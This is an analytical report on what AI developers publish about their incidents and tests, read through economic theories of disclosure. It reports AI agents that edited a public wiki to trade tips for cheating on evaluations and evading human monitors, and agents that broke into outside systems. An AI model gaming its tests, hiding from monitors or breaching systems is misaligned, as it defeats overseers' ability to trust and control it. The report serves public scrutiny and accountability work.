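# What AI developers disclose about their own incidents and tests, and how outsiders read it

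## What developers record and what they publish

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, and investigate when a model does something nobody intended. Most of the evidence stays inside the company, which decides how much to publish. Researchers, journalists, regulators and customers have to judge the models from what it publishes.

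In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI spent roughly two months on DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki. The agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser, made more than 15,000 edits and traded tips for cheating on OpenAI's tests. Reuters made the episode public in early September, and OpenAI confirmed it only afterwards, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026).

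OpenAI presumably had logs of the agents' work all along, whether or not anybody had opened them, because the agents were working on its own test tasks. How much the company knew before September is less clear. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks, but OpenAI gave no date in its first statement. Nightingale, the group of outside researchers who documented the activity, saw it stop abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. This also suggests that people at the company already knew about the wiki, but it does not prove who knew what.

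### Two kinds of record

An evaluation record is the results, settings and logs of the tests that a developer runs on its model or hires others to run. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), a policy published on May 28 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes how OpenAI builds such a record. Staff run automated tests on a new model and use the scores as a proxy for real danger. To judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, they add evidence that takes longer to gather, such as red-teaming (experts try to provoke the model into misbehaving) and expensive tests by outside firms. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, then advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

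An incident record is a developer's account of an event in which its system did something unintended that harmed someone, or could have. At OpenAI, response teams produce these records. They follow an internal plan and try to establish the root cause, scope and impact. When OpenAI finds a flaw in another company's software, a security program manager keeps the records under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*.

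Developers keep these files, though outsiders sometimes have some of the information first. Irregular, a company that ran tests for several developers, told four of them in late July 2026 that their models had breached systems during its tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*.

It is hard to establish who inside a developer can open the files. OpenAI's framework promises to notify "appropriate internal teams" of an incident but does not name them. People outside those teams may well learn of incidents too. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, in The Indian Express, cites five people familiar with the company who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many of its projects. Their account concerns code, and test logs may be more tightly controlled, but the employees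 who talked to Reuters about the wiki evidently did not need to be executives to know of it.

### The documents that reach the public

The best-known public document is the system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Google DeepMind often calls its version a model card. Samadi (2026) argues in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* that a card mixes kinds of evidence that don't support equally strong claims. A benchmark score supports a claim about one specified task. A red-team finding proves that a weakness exists but gives little evidence of how common it is. If a company reports that its safety board reviewed the release, readers learn that a review took place but not whether it was any good.

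In a safety framework, a developer states in advance which test results would trigger which safeguards. The framework doesn't contain the results themselves. OpenAI, for instance, sorts a model's ability to help with cyberattacks into three tiers. One way for a model to reach the third is to find, without human help, previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. Readers need the framework to make sense of the card, because a score means little until they know what the company said it would do in response.

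In a risk report, a developer uses its tests and safeguards to argue how much danger remains. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is its Safety and Security Model Report, where it documents its risk assessments. It then publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or elsewhere at launch, wording that lets the company choose which details to publish. OpenAI decides every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update, and it may skip one if, among other reasons, it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

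An incident report describes a single event. OpenAI began publishing them regularly on September 16, 2026, with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behavior that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, each report is meant to cover what happened, any harm, and how staff discovered it.

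People from another organization write the outside reviewer's summary, describing what they saw when the developer gave them access. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI gave access to three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations.

### From model card to system card

The system card grew out of the model card, a much shorter document. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018, formally published in 2019), Mitchell and colleagues proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should attach a model card with its test results, broken down by the groups of people it might affect, such as by age, sex or skin type. They wrote two examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence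 models* (2021) describes the intended length as a page or two. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists the card's nine headings, which start with basic facts about the model and its purpose, go on to the data used to train and test it and its scores, and end with ethical questions and warnings to users.

The main worry behind the proposal was unfairness, since a model might work well on average but badly for some group, and reporting results by group would reveal this. Completing the cards was voluntary. *MetaGAI* (2026), a paper on generating them automatically, cites a 2024 analysis by Liang and colleagues of a large number of cards, which found that the sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete.

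Samadi traces how developers moved from model cards to system cards. Meta objected in 2022 that a product may contain many models, ranking rules and interface choices that a card for a single model doesn't describe, and it published a "system card" explaining how Instagram orders its feed. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 focused on the model's risks. More than fifty experts took part in the testing, and OpenAI warned that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete. In the GPT-4o card, it added a scorecard tied to its own risk thresholds. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 covered weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, alignment and the model's own welfare.

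By then, the cards had long outgrown their original page or two. OpenAI also moved some of its safety material to web pages that it can update. These are easier to navigate than a fixed file, but Samadi worries about whether readers will still be able to find and cite earlier claims. The cards, which began with a description of a smile detector, now occasionally report incidents too, though readers have to know to look there. When OpenAI had to explain its silence about the wiki, it pointed to its page on GPT-5.6, among other places, for earlier reports of agents using the internet in unintended ways. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* includes the full statement.

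### From the event to the reader

Before outsiders can learn from an incident, someone has to notice it, record it, decide it is reportable, choose the facts, write them up and date the publication. Others may then check the account, and people read it. Information can be lost at each stage, and the wiki case involves nearly all of them.

OpenAI says it may detect incidents through channels including automated monitoring, employees, user complaints, regulators and the press, so it expects outsiders to notice some events first. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the wiki in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agent behavior, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. Noticing an event helps only if somebody then writes it up. A transcript, the log of what an agent wrote, reasoned and did, can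 sit on a server for months without anyone turning it into an incident record.

OpenAI's most important decision in the wiki case was probably how to categorize it. The company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be covered in publications such as system cards. It treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident, so it followed its playbook for those and, by its own account, told the public the next day. OpenAI withheld the wiki episode because, in its view, no security incident had occurred and the behavior resembled cases it had already reported, according to The Business Times article *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

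A second case of a familiar kind teaches researchers little about what models can do, but readers need such cases to learn how often models do it. OpenAI warned that its six reports of September 16 should not be taken as a measure of frequency, and a company that leaves out cases because they resemble earlier ones will never provide that measure. Under the new framework, any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it and which facts to share. This is still an improvement on OpenAI's earlier practice, which the company called "ad hoc." It often waited until it had several cases to put in one report, or added them to the card for the next model.

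Accounts of the same incident can also differ in wording. OpenAI's statement said the agents "wrote to several internet sites", while Reuters described them as hijacking a wiki. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the activity a hacking attempt, which OpenAI disputed. All three were describing edits to a site that anyone may edit, but readers would understand the event differently depending on which description they saw.

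Publication dates can also mislead. The four developers that Irregular warned in late July disclosed separately over about seven weeks, with Google last, so the public saw separate stories about what Irregular regards as a single issue. OpenAI published its six reports on one day, but it had discovered one of the cases on August 9, another on July 9 and at least two on May 25, almost four months before publication, according to the list in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI aims to publish future reports in six business days if they are ready and twelve if they need minor investigation, but it sets no timetable for complex cases, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The complex cases are likely to include the serious ones.

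Outsiders could check the wiki story because the wiki was public. Nightingale could count the edits, read the messages and look up where the traffic came from without asking OpenAI for anything. A test that goes wrong entirely inside a company's network leaves no public record for outsiders to check.

Even an accurate account can mislead readers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, the Canadian government department behind the Canadian AI Safety Institute, gives an example in which one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The gap may be due to chance, because the 95% confidence interval around the first score, the range one would expect from repeating the test with similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. If the developer leaves out the interval, or readers skip it, most will conclude that the second model is better.

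### Lying, omission, favorable wording and justified withholding

Critics and defenders of AI companies often confuse lying with other acts. Lying means asserting what one believes to be false, and the reporting on the wiki does not establish that OpenAI did so. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, which can be true even if executives pressured employees to keep quiet, as the employees said in Nolan's account.

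Developers can more fairly be accused of omission than of lying. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and according to Ryan, the company refused to answer. The refusal was not a lie, because it asserted nothing, but it left the two congressmen uninformed. Developers can also use favorable wording, making true statements that suggest a better conclusion than the full facts support. For example, the statement that the agents "wrote to several internet sites" is true, but it does not mention that they were swapping ways to cheat and to hide from human monitors.

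Developers can also have good reasons to withhold information. Publishing the details of an attack may help the next attacker. Transcripts can contain the private data of users or third parties. Training methods are trade secrets, and rivals read system cards. A test loses its value once its questions are public, because later models may train on them. Some reasons are temporary. Outlook India's *You Are Freed* explains that OpenAI may delay an incident report if, for example, a model has discovered an unknown flaw in widely used software. The company usually reports such flaws privately to whoever maintains the software. Trade secrecy deserves the most suspicion of these reasons, because it protects the company that invokes it.

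ISED goes further and recommends "selective disclosure". In this report, the term means publishing part of what one knows, with the choice made by the party that the record describes. It is usually an accusation, but the Canadian guide treats it as good practice within limits. Evaluators should be as open as possible by default. They may withhold some material, mostly about the design of a test: questions about weapons or cyberattacks, working methods for getting around a model's safeguards, and a share of the test set, perhaps a large one, to keep it out of training data. They should still explain how they built and validated the hidden material, with made-up examples if necessary. They can also give the public a safe account, governments and other trusted bodies more detail, and the developer the full findings, including the vulnerabilities it has to fix.

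That list of things to hold back does not include bad or embarrassing results. The guide covers tests rather than incidents, so it fits the wiki only loosely, but its reasoning applies well enough. The agents' messages included tips on hacking and on evading human monitors, and OpenAI would have had good reasons to keep those tips private. Those reasons do not apply to the fact that the agents had been posting them.

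## When silence should count as bad news

For most of August 2026, hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew that its agents had been editing a German wiki. OpenAI had published nothing about it, but readers couldn't hold the silence against the company because they didn't know there was anything to report. If OpenAI had released a new flagship model without any test results on cyberattacks, many of the same readers would have noticed and asked why. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when people should treat silence as bad news, mostly silence from sellers and company managers.

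### The unraveling argument

Suppose a merchant sells apples in closed boxes. He knows how many apples each box holds and may print a number on the label, but he can't lie, because buyers will count the apples later. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used this example and concluded that buyers should assume a box with no label is empty. If it held three apples, the merchant could have printed "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box labeled "at least six" holds exactly six, since a merchant with seven apples would have printed "at least seven."

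*Estimating Structural Models of Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchy Thinking in the Field* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2013) illustrates the argument with film studios that decide whether to show a film to critics before its release. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and studios hide every film below 50. Audiences will then expect a hidden film to be worth 25, the average of the hidden ones. A studio with a film worth 40 now loses by hiding it, so it invites the critics, as does every other studio with a film above 25. The films that remain hidden are worth 12.5 on average, so studios with films above 12.5 stop hiding them too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the very worst films stay hidden.

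*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) makes essentially the same argument using a game between a salesman and a buyer. The salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Since he could always reveal everything, he hides data only when the buyer's estimate will be at least as high as it would be with all the data. So the buyer never underestimates a product. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives is also right on average, which would be impossible if the buyer overestimated some products and underestimated none. The buyer therefore makes the same estimate as under full disclosure.

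Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", because the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavorable data. Buyers don't have to learn this skepticism from experience. Grossman chose to model a monopolist who sells to each customer only once, because such a seller has the most to gain from misleading customers. Even this seller discloses everything, as long as his customers think about why he might leave something out.

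Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only some of the data. If a salesman has 20 test results and the buyer can read only five, the salesman reports the best five. The buyer should then assume that each of the other 15 is no better than the worst of the five. This buyer isn't fooled, but learns much less than a buyer who could read all 20.

Unraveling depends on strong assumptions. Buyers must be able to check what the seller discloses, and disclosing must cost the seller nothing. Buyers must also know that the seller has the information, and be skeptical enough to infer bad news when the seller withholds it.

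Silence counts as bad news only if buyers can check the seller's claims. Grossman points out that anyone can count the oranges in a box, but nobody can settle whether a product will "make the buyer happy". Similarly, a doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but not that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Every bad doctor can make that second claim too, so patients learn nothing from hearing it or from not hearing it. In *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, Dye (1986) tries to explain why managers disclose selectively, and acknowledges that the results depend on managers being able to make verifiable announcements.

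### When disclosing has a cost

Companies often lose something by disclosing. Publishing a promising sales figure, for example, may help competitors decide which market to enter. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting scholar who later surveyed the field in *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), added this kind of loss to the theory in 1983. The unraveling then stops partway, because managers with good news disclose it despite the loss, while managers with mediocre or bad news stay silent.

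A simple example shows where disclosure stops. Suppose the safety of AI models is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every developer knows its own model's level, and publishing is as bad for a developer as a drop of c in readers' estimate of its model. Developers below some threshold t stay silent, so readers estimate their models at t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c. If c is 0.1, developers below 0.2 stay silent and readers estimate their models at 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

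Readers in this example judge silent developers correctly on average, but they can't tell a model at 0.19 from one at 0.01. They also have to consider that a silent developer may have a passable result and a trade secret to protect. Silence is still bad news, but less bad than in Grossman's case, where it meant the worst possible result.

The only burdens that count here are those that come from publishing itself, which a developer with a fairly good result would also bear. A fall in readers' opinion doesn't count. Managers may well want to avoid the embarrassment of publishing a bad result, but skeptical readers would think just as badly of the company if it said nothing.

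Grossman considered the extreme case where disclosure costs more than the difference in value between the best product and the worst. If sellers have no other way to prove quality, buyers treat them all alike. But sellers may be able to offer a warranty instead. A lawyer can't easily explain to a client why each of his past defeats was not his fault, but he can agree to charge far less if he loses the case. Grossman showed that buyers should be suspicious of any seller who offers less than a full warranty, because a seller with a reliable product would gain nothing by limiting it. Warranties work only if both sides can see afterwards whether the product failed, as they can when a car breaks down. An AI developer's customers may never hear about a failure inside the company.

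### When readers don't know whether there is anything to disclose

Verrecchia's explanation doesn't cover information that a company could release without harming its business. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information such as annual earnings forecasts, which would affect the share price but not the earnings themselves. A manager can stay silent without being penalized if investors aren't sure that he has a forecast. Milgrom had noticed that his own proof assumed buyers could detect concealment. He suggested a way to relax this assumption but did not pursue it.

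The idea also applies to AI developers. Suppose again that a model's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With probability p, a developer has tested its model and knows how safe it is. Otherwise, it has no evidence and can't prove that it has none. Publishing takes no money or effort, developers can't lie, and each one wants readers to think its model is as safe as possible.

Let t be the estimate readers would form if a developer said nothing. A developer with evidence publishes a result above t, because doing so raises readers' opinion, and stays silent about a result below t.

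To find t, consider who is silent. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their models average 1/2. Another share, pt, have evidence but are hiding a result below t, and their models average t/2. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so they take the weighted average:

t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is:

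t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

When p is 0.75, t is 1/3. To check this, suppose there are 1,200 developers. The 300 without evidence have models that average 1/2. Of the 900 with evidence, the 300 with results below 1/3 stay silent, and their models average 1/6. The models of all 600 silent developers therefore average 1/3, which equals t. Readers are right to be suspicious of silence, but half of the silent developers have no evidence to disclose.

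If p rises to 0.96, perhaps because testing has become standard practice, the threshold drops to 1/6. Only 48 of the 1,200 developers then have no evidence, and 192 are hiding a bad result.

| Probability that a developer has evidence | Threshold t | Developers that stay silent | Silent developers that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 96% | 0.17 | 20% | 80% |
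| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

The surer readers are that a developer ran a test, the less the developer can hide by saying nothing. If readers are certain, then p is 1, t is 0, and the unraveling argument applies in full.

The improvement is slow, though. In this example, the share of developers that stay silent equals the square root of 1 − p, so readers' doubt that a developer has evidence must fall by three quarters to halve the silence. Even when only 1% of developers have no evidence, another 9% stay silent to hide a bad result.

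Readers underrate the models of developers that really have no evidence. These models average 1/2, but readers put them at 1/3 when p is 0.75 and at 1/6 when p is 0.96. This gives the developers a good reason to run the test, and the reason gets stronger as testing becomes more common.

### How people treat silence in practice

All of these models assume that readers reason well about silence, and people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to share private information with a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, whereas under unraveling almost all of them would have disclosed.

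The researchers also asked both sides about their beliefs, and the answers help explain the result. Senders who expected receivers to be lenient withheld more, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback. The senders seem to have understood their audience fairly well, so their withholding wasn't simply a mistake that experience would correct.

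Film studios provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues studied all 1,414 films that opened in more than 600 American theaters between 2000 and 2009. Studios had withheld roughly one in ten from critics until release. These were mostly poor films, with an average critics' score of 30 out of 100 and none above 67, so a moviegoer who noticed the missing reviews should have expected little. The researchers compared the takings of withheld and reviewed films, adjusting for quality, budget, advertising, stars, genre, number of theaters and other factors. If audiences had drawn the right conclusion from the missing reviews, the adjusted takings would have been the same.

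Films withheld from critics earned about 20 to 30% more than similar films that critics had seen. *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), by the same researchers, covers 1,303 films and puts the difference at 10 to 30%. Matching withheld films with the reviewed films most like them raised the estimate to between 35 and 55%.

Audiences also seem to have been disappointed. Fans on IMDb rated withheld films about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than reviewed films of comparable quality, as one would expect if the missing reviews had drawn in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. The premium was smaller in Mexico, where films typically opened later, after American reviews were available.

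This evidence doesn't prove that studios made money by hiding films, because, as Brown and colleagues warn, studios may have picked the films that stood to gain most from it. A bad film with an excellent trailer would be an obvious candidate. But if trailers explained the premium, it should have been larger for films with unusually big marketing budgets, and it was smaller. The premium also comes mostly from the second half of the period, and between 2000 and 2005 it was too small to distinguish from chance.

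Among films with budget figures, studios withheld 43 of 778 (about 6%) in those early years and 93 of 525 (about 18%) from 2006 to 2009. The paper suggests that studios may have been quicker to learn how trusting their audiences were than audiences were to learn about the studios, but it allows for other explanations.

They then compared a model in which every moviegoer follows the unraveling argument to its end with one in which people stop after different numbers of steps. In the second model, the least strategic viewers assume a film without reviews is average, at 50, and those who think one step further put it at 25. This model fits the data better, and it implies about as much reasoning as researchers have found in laboratory subjects. Some moviegoers probably didn't know that critics hadn't seen the film, but the studio benefits just as much from them as from people who noticed and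 drew no conclusion.

Trusting readers can limit unraveling as much as doubt about whether a test exists. Suppose everyone knows that all developers have test results. A share n of readers treats a silent developer as average, at 1/2, while the rest correctly estimate it at t/2. If developers care about the average opinion, the threshold is t = n/(1 + n). When half of readers are trusting, t is 1/3, the same as when all readers were skeptical but a quarter of developers had no evidence. When a fifth are trusting, t is 1/6. So the public needs to question why results are missing, as well as know that a test took place.

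### Which assumptions hold for AI developers

Outsiders can check some of what AI developers publish. If a company reports a score on a public benchmark for a model anyone can use, others can run the benchmark themselves, and a company that expects this has good reason to be accurate. Outsiders can't check a company's account of a test on an unreleased model, or of an incident that, unlike the wiki edits, left no public trace.

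Publishing a result that a company already has takes little effort, though some details may help attackers or rivals. That risk can explain why a developer leaves out the questions in a weapons test, but it doesn't explain well why the developer would leave out the fact that it ran the test, or roughly how the model did. The less effort and risk it would have taken to publish the missing information, the more suspicious readers should be.

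The theory also assumes that everyone agrees on what good news is. Grossman ranks products by what buyers will pay, and his buyers are identical. But a high score on a test of hacking ability might alarm a regulator and impress an investor. A developer that withholds the score could be hiding a high one from the regulator or a low one from the investor, so a reader who assumes the worst has to decide whether that means a dangerous model or a weak one.

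Developers also differ from Grossman's monopolist in that they release new models every few months to largely the same customers. This should make them more open, because their reputation could suffer if people discover what they left out. But readers of system cards seldom find out what a company withheld, so they get little feedback that might make them more skeptical. Moviegoers, by contrast, could read the reviews within days of a film's release and compare them with what they had expected. Other AI companies and professional evaluators probably interpret omissions well, since they know which tests are routine. Most customers don't, and a company that cares mainly about customers can ignore the experts.

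How sure readers can be that evidence exists differs most between tests and incidents. OpenAI almost certainly has results from the automated tests it describes in its framework, so if one is missing at launch, readers should assume it is probably unflattering unless the company gives a convincing reason. They should be similarly suspicious when a system card is missing. They have less reason for suspicion when the missing result is from a test that only some developers run.

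For incidents, p may be low, and readers can't easily estimate it. No one expects a particular incident on a particular date, so a month without a report could mean that nothing happened, nobody noticed, or the company decided not to publish. Like Dye's developer without evidence, an honest company can't prove that it has nothing to report. Publishing regular reports, as OpenAI began to do in September 2026, doesn't solve this problem while the company still chooses which cases to include.

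Outsiders can learn more from a company's silence after a direct question, because a company with nothing to hide had the chance to say so. Representatives Ryan and Casar asked OpenAI about cases like the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI knew of none, it could easily have answered no, and a false answer to members of Congress would have been dangerous if the truth came out later. Ryan reported that OpenAI refused to answer. That refusal was worse news than an ordinary month without incident reports, although a cautious legal department might refuse such questions whatever the facts.

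## How test results are selected and framed

Milgrom's salesman had 20 test results and showed the buyer the best five. An AI developer has more freedom, because before publishing a system card it decides which tests to run, which version of the model to test, how hard to push it, which runs to count, what to compare the scores with, which score would be alarming, and when to publish. A developer can make all of these choices in good faith and still produce a card that makes the model look better than it is, because readers rarely see the alternatives.

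### Which tests to run

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines what developers report about seven social effects of their models: bias, harmful content, uneven performance across groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the labor of the people who prepare data and moderate content. It scores 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, 152 of which came entirely from outsiders. It also draws on interviews with developers.

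The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including bias and environmental impact, it had declined over time. Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards largely to expose unfair performance, so developers have moved some way from that purpose. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously. The comparison favors them, though, because many research groups can each study one problem for as long as they like, while a developer has to cover everything by launch day.

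But only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, how much moderation work people did, what the model cost and what hardware it trained on. People interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that companies often give these disclosures low priority unless they help the product win customers or a regulation requires them. When a test result is missing, readers also can't tell whether the developer never ran the test or ran it and disliked the outcome. In Dye's model, the same ambiguity protects managers who stay silent.

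### How hard to push the model

A model's score depends on the tools it has, the instructions it gets and the number of attempts it is allowed. Testers call the effort they put into these factors "elicitation". Developers try hard to get high scores on ordinary benchmarks, but they have less reason to do so on tests of dangerous abilities, because a low score may let them release the model with fewer safeguards.

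In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that its predecessor scored 0.21. METR had earlier obtained a score of 0.51 from the predecessor on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for the predecessor was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. A reader who had only Anthropic's figures would have seen a small improvement between models and could not have known that both scores were probably far too low.

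Meta ran hacking tests on one of its models and concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion turned out to be correct, but its tests hadn't established it.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, allowing the model one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model with a 15% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. The second figure is more relevant for users who can easily recognize a correct answer, because they will keep trying until they get one.

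### Which version to test

Thorough tests take time, and developers often adjust a model until shortly before its release, so the released model may differ from the one tested. In December 2024, OpenAI drew criticism for a safety report whose benchmark results came from a different version of a model than the one it had deployed, according to *Open AI CEO Sam Altman* (2025). The scores were accurate, but readers couldn't tell from them how the deployed version would have done.

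In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick similarly confused users when it reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking, because they found it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* gives a likely explanation: Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users.

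### Keeping the best of many scores

Meta had also tested many other versions on the same ranking, Chatbot Arena, before Llama 4 came out. Visitors to the site type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The operator, now called Arena, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from who beat whom, much as chess ratings do.

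A company could test its variants in these contests under false names, release one and never publish the scores of the rest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined several sources of data covering 2 million contests. It sampled contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, all tested in March, and ten from Google.

This practice raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Each variant's score is its true strength plus some luck, which depends on who voted and what they asked. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. If a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, it publishes the luckiest one. That score will be higher than the variant's true strength unless all ten were unlucky, which happens once in 1,024 times.

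Suppose the luck follows a bell curve and is independent from one variant to the next. Then the best of N equally good variants exceeds its true value, on average, by this many standard errors:

∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single variant scores below x. The product covers the case where one of the N variants scores x and the other N − 1 score lower. For ten variants, the answer is 1.54.

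| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 10 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | 11 |

Most of the benefit of reporting only the best-scoring variant comes from the first few variants tested. Adding a margin of error doesn't correct for this selection. A 95% confidence interval should miss the true value 5% of the time, but an interval around the best of ten scores misses it about 22% of the time, nearly always by being too high.

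Singh and colleagues tested this with one of Cohere's models. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking. They entered two identical copies without telling the operator. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points each way, so a 17-point gap between identical copies is unremarkable. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

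Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so there was no evidence of a real difference. That is true, but the researchers had made the copies identical so that any difference would be due to luck, and luck alone put them four places apart.

The more serious dispute is over the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing only ten. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical response to an earlier version, the operator objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread and didn't use the Bradley-Terry method. The researchers have since redone the simulation with that method.

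The operator also objected that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants. If a company tries 20 variants and releases the one that people really do like best, the ranking correctly reflects their preference. This seems right to me about the ranking, though a variant that wins votes in short chats may be worse at other things.

Arena estimated that luck alone would produce a gain of around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes. The table gives the same figure for a standard error of five points, so the two sides disagree less about the effect of luck than their exchange suggests.

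Arena denied favoring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and suspected that only some developers knew they could enter several. Arena promised to state the rule explicitly. It also promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes.

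Willison, who writes a weblog about AI, thought the operator's first response avoided the most interesting point, which was that companies could still withdraw the variants that did badly without anybody seeing their scores. Those scores would have helped the public judge how reliably each company builds good models. Singh and colleagues want the operator to publish every score permanently.

Chatbot Arena's best defense is that new votes keep arriving after a model's release, so a lucky score drifts back toward the true value. A company publishes the score in a system card once, so any luck stays in it unless someone repeats the test. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lowest score makes the model look safest, and the lowest of ten equally good runs is on average 1.54 standard errors too low. The Arena evidence concerns a popularity ranking and doesn't show that any developer has picked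 its safety results this way. But readers can't rule it out unless the developer says how many runs it made and what happened to all of them.

### Which comparison to print

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) compared three developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of what an outsider needs to know to judge a test of chemical or biological abilities. McCaslin had led the work on the checklist. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all dated from spring 2025, before the checklist existed. They were among the most detailed available, so the results probably overstate how much the industry as a whole disclosed.

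For most tests, two of the three researchers independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object before finalizing the scores.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partially satisfied by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully satisfied. No developer satisfied nearly that many on any single test. OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Developers could therefore improve a lot just by copying each other. For example, Google reported confidence intervals for a virology test but not the scores of human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported the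 experts' scores but not confidence intervals.

None of the three companies met the other seven criteria. They published no example questions, didn't fully describe their elicitation methods, and didn't say what result would have proved their conclusions wrong. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a weak test.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that it was somewhat better than those models, but not whether it was capable enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of the virology test than the model did. Even so, the same scores fit both "better than our last model" and "at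 least as good as experts", which would leave most readers with quite different impressions.

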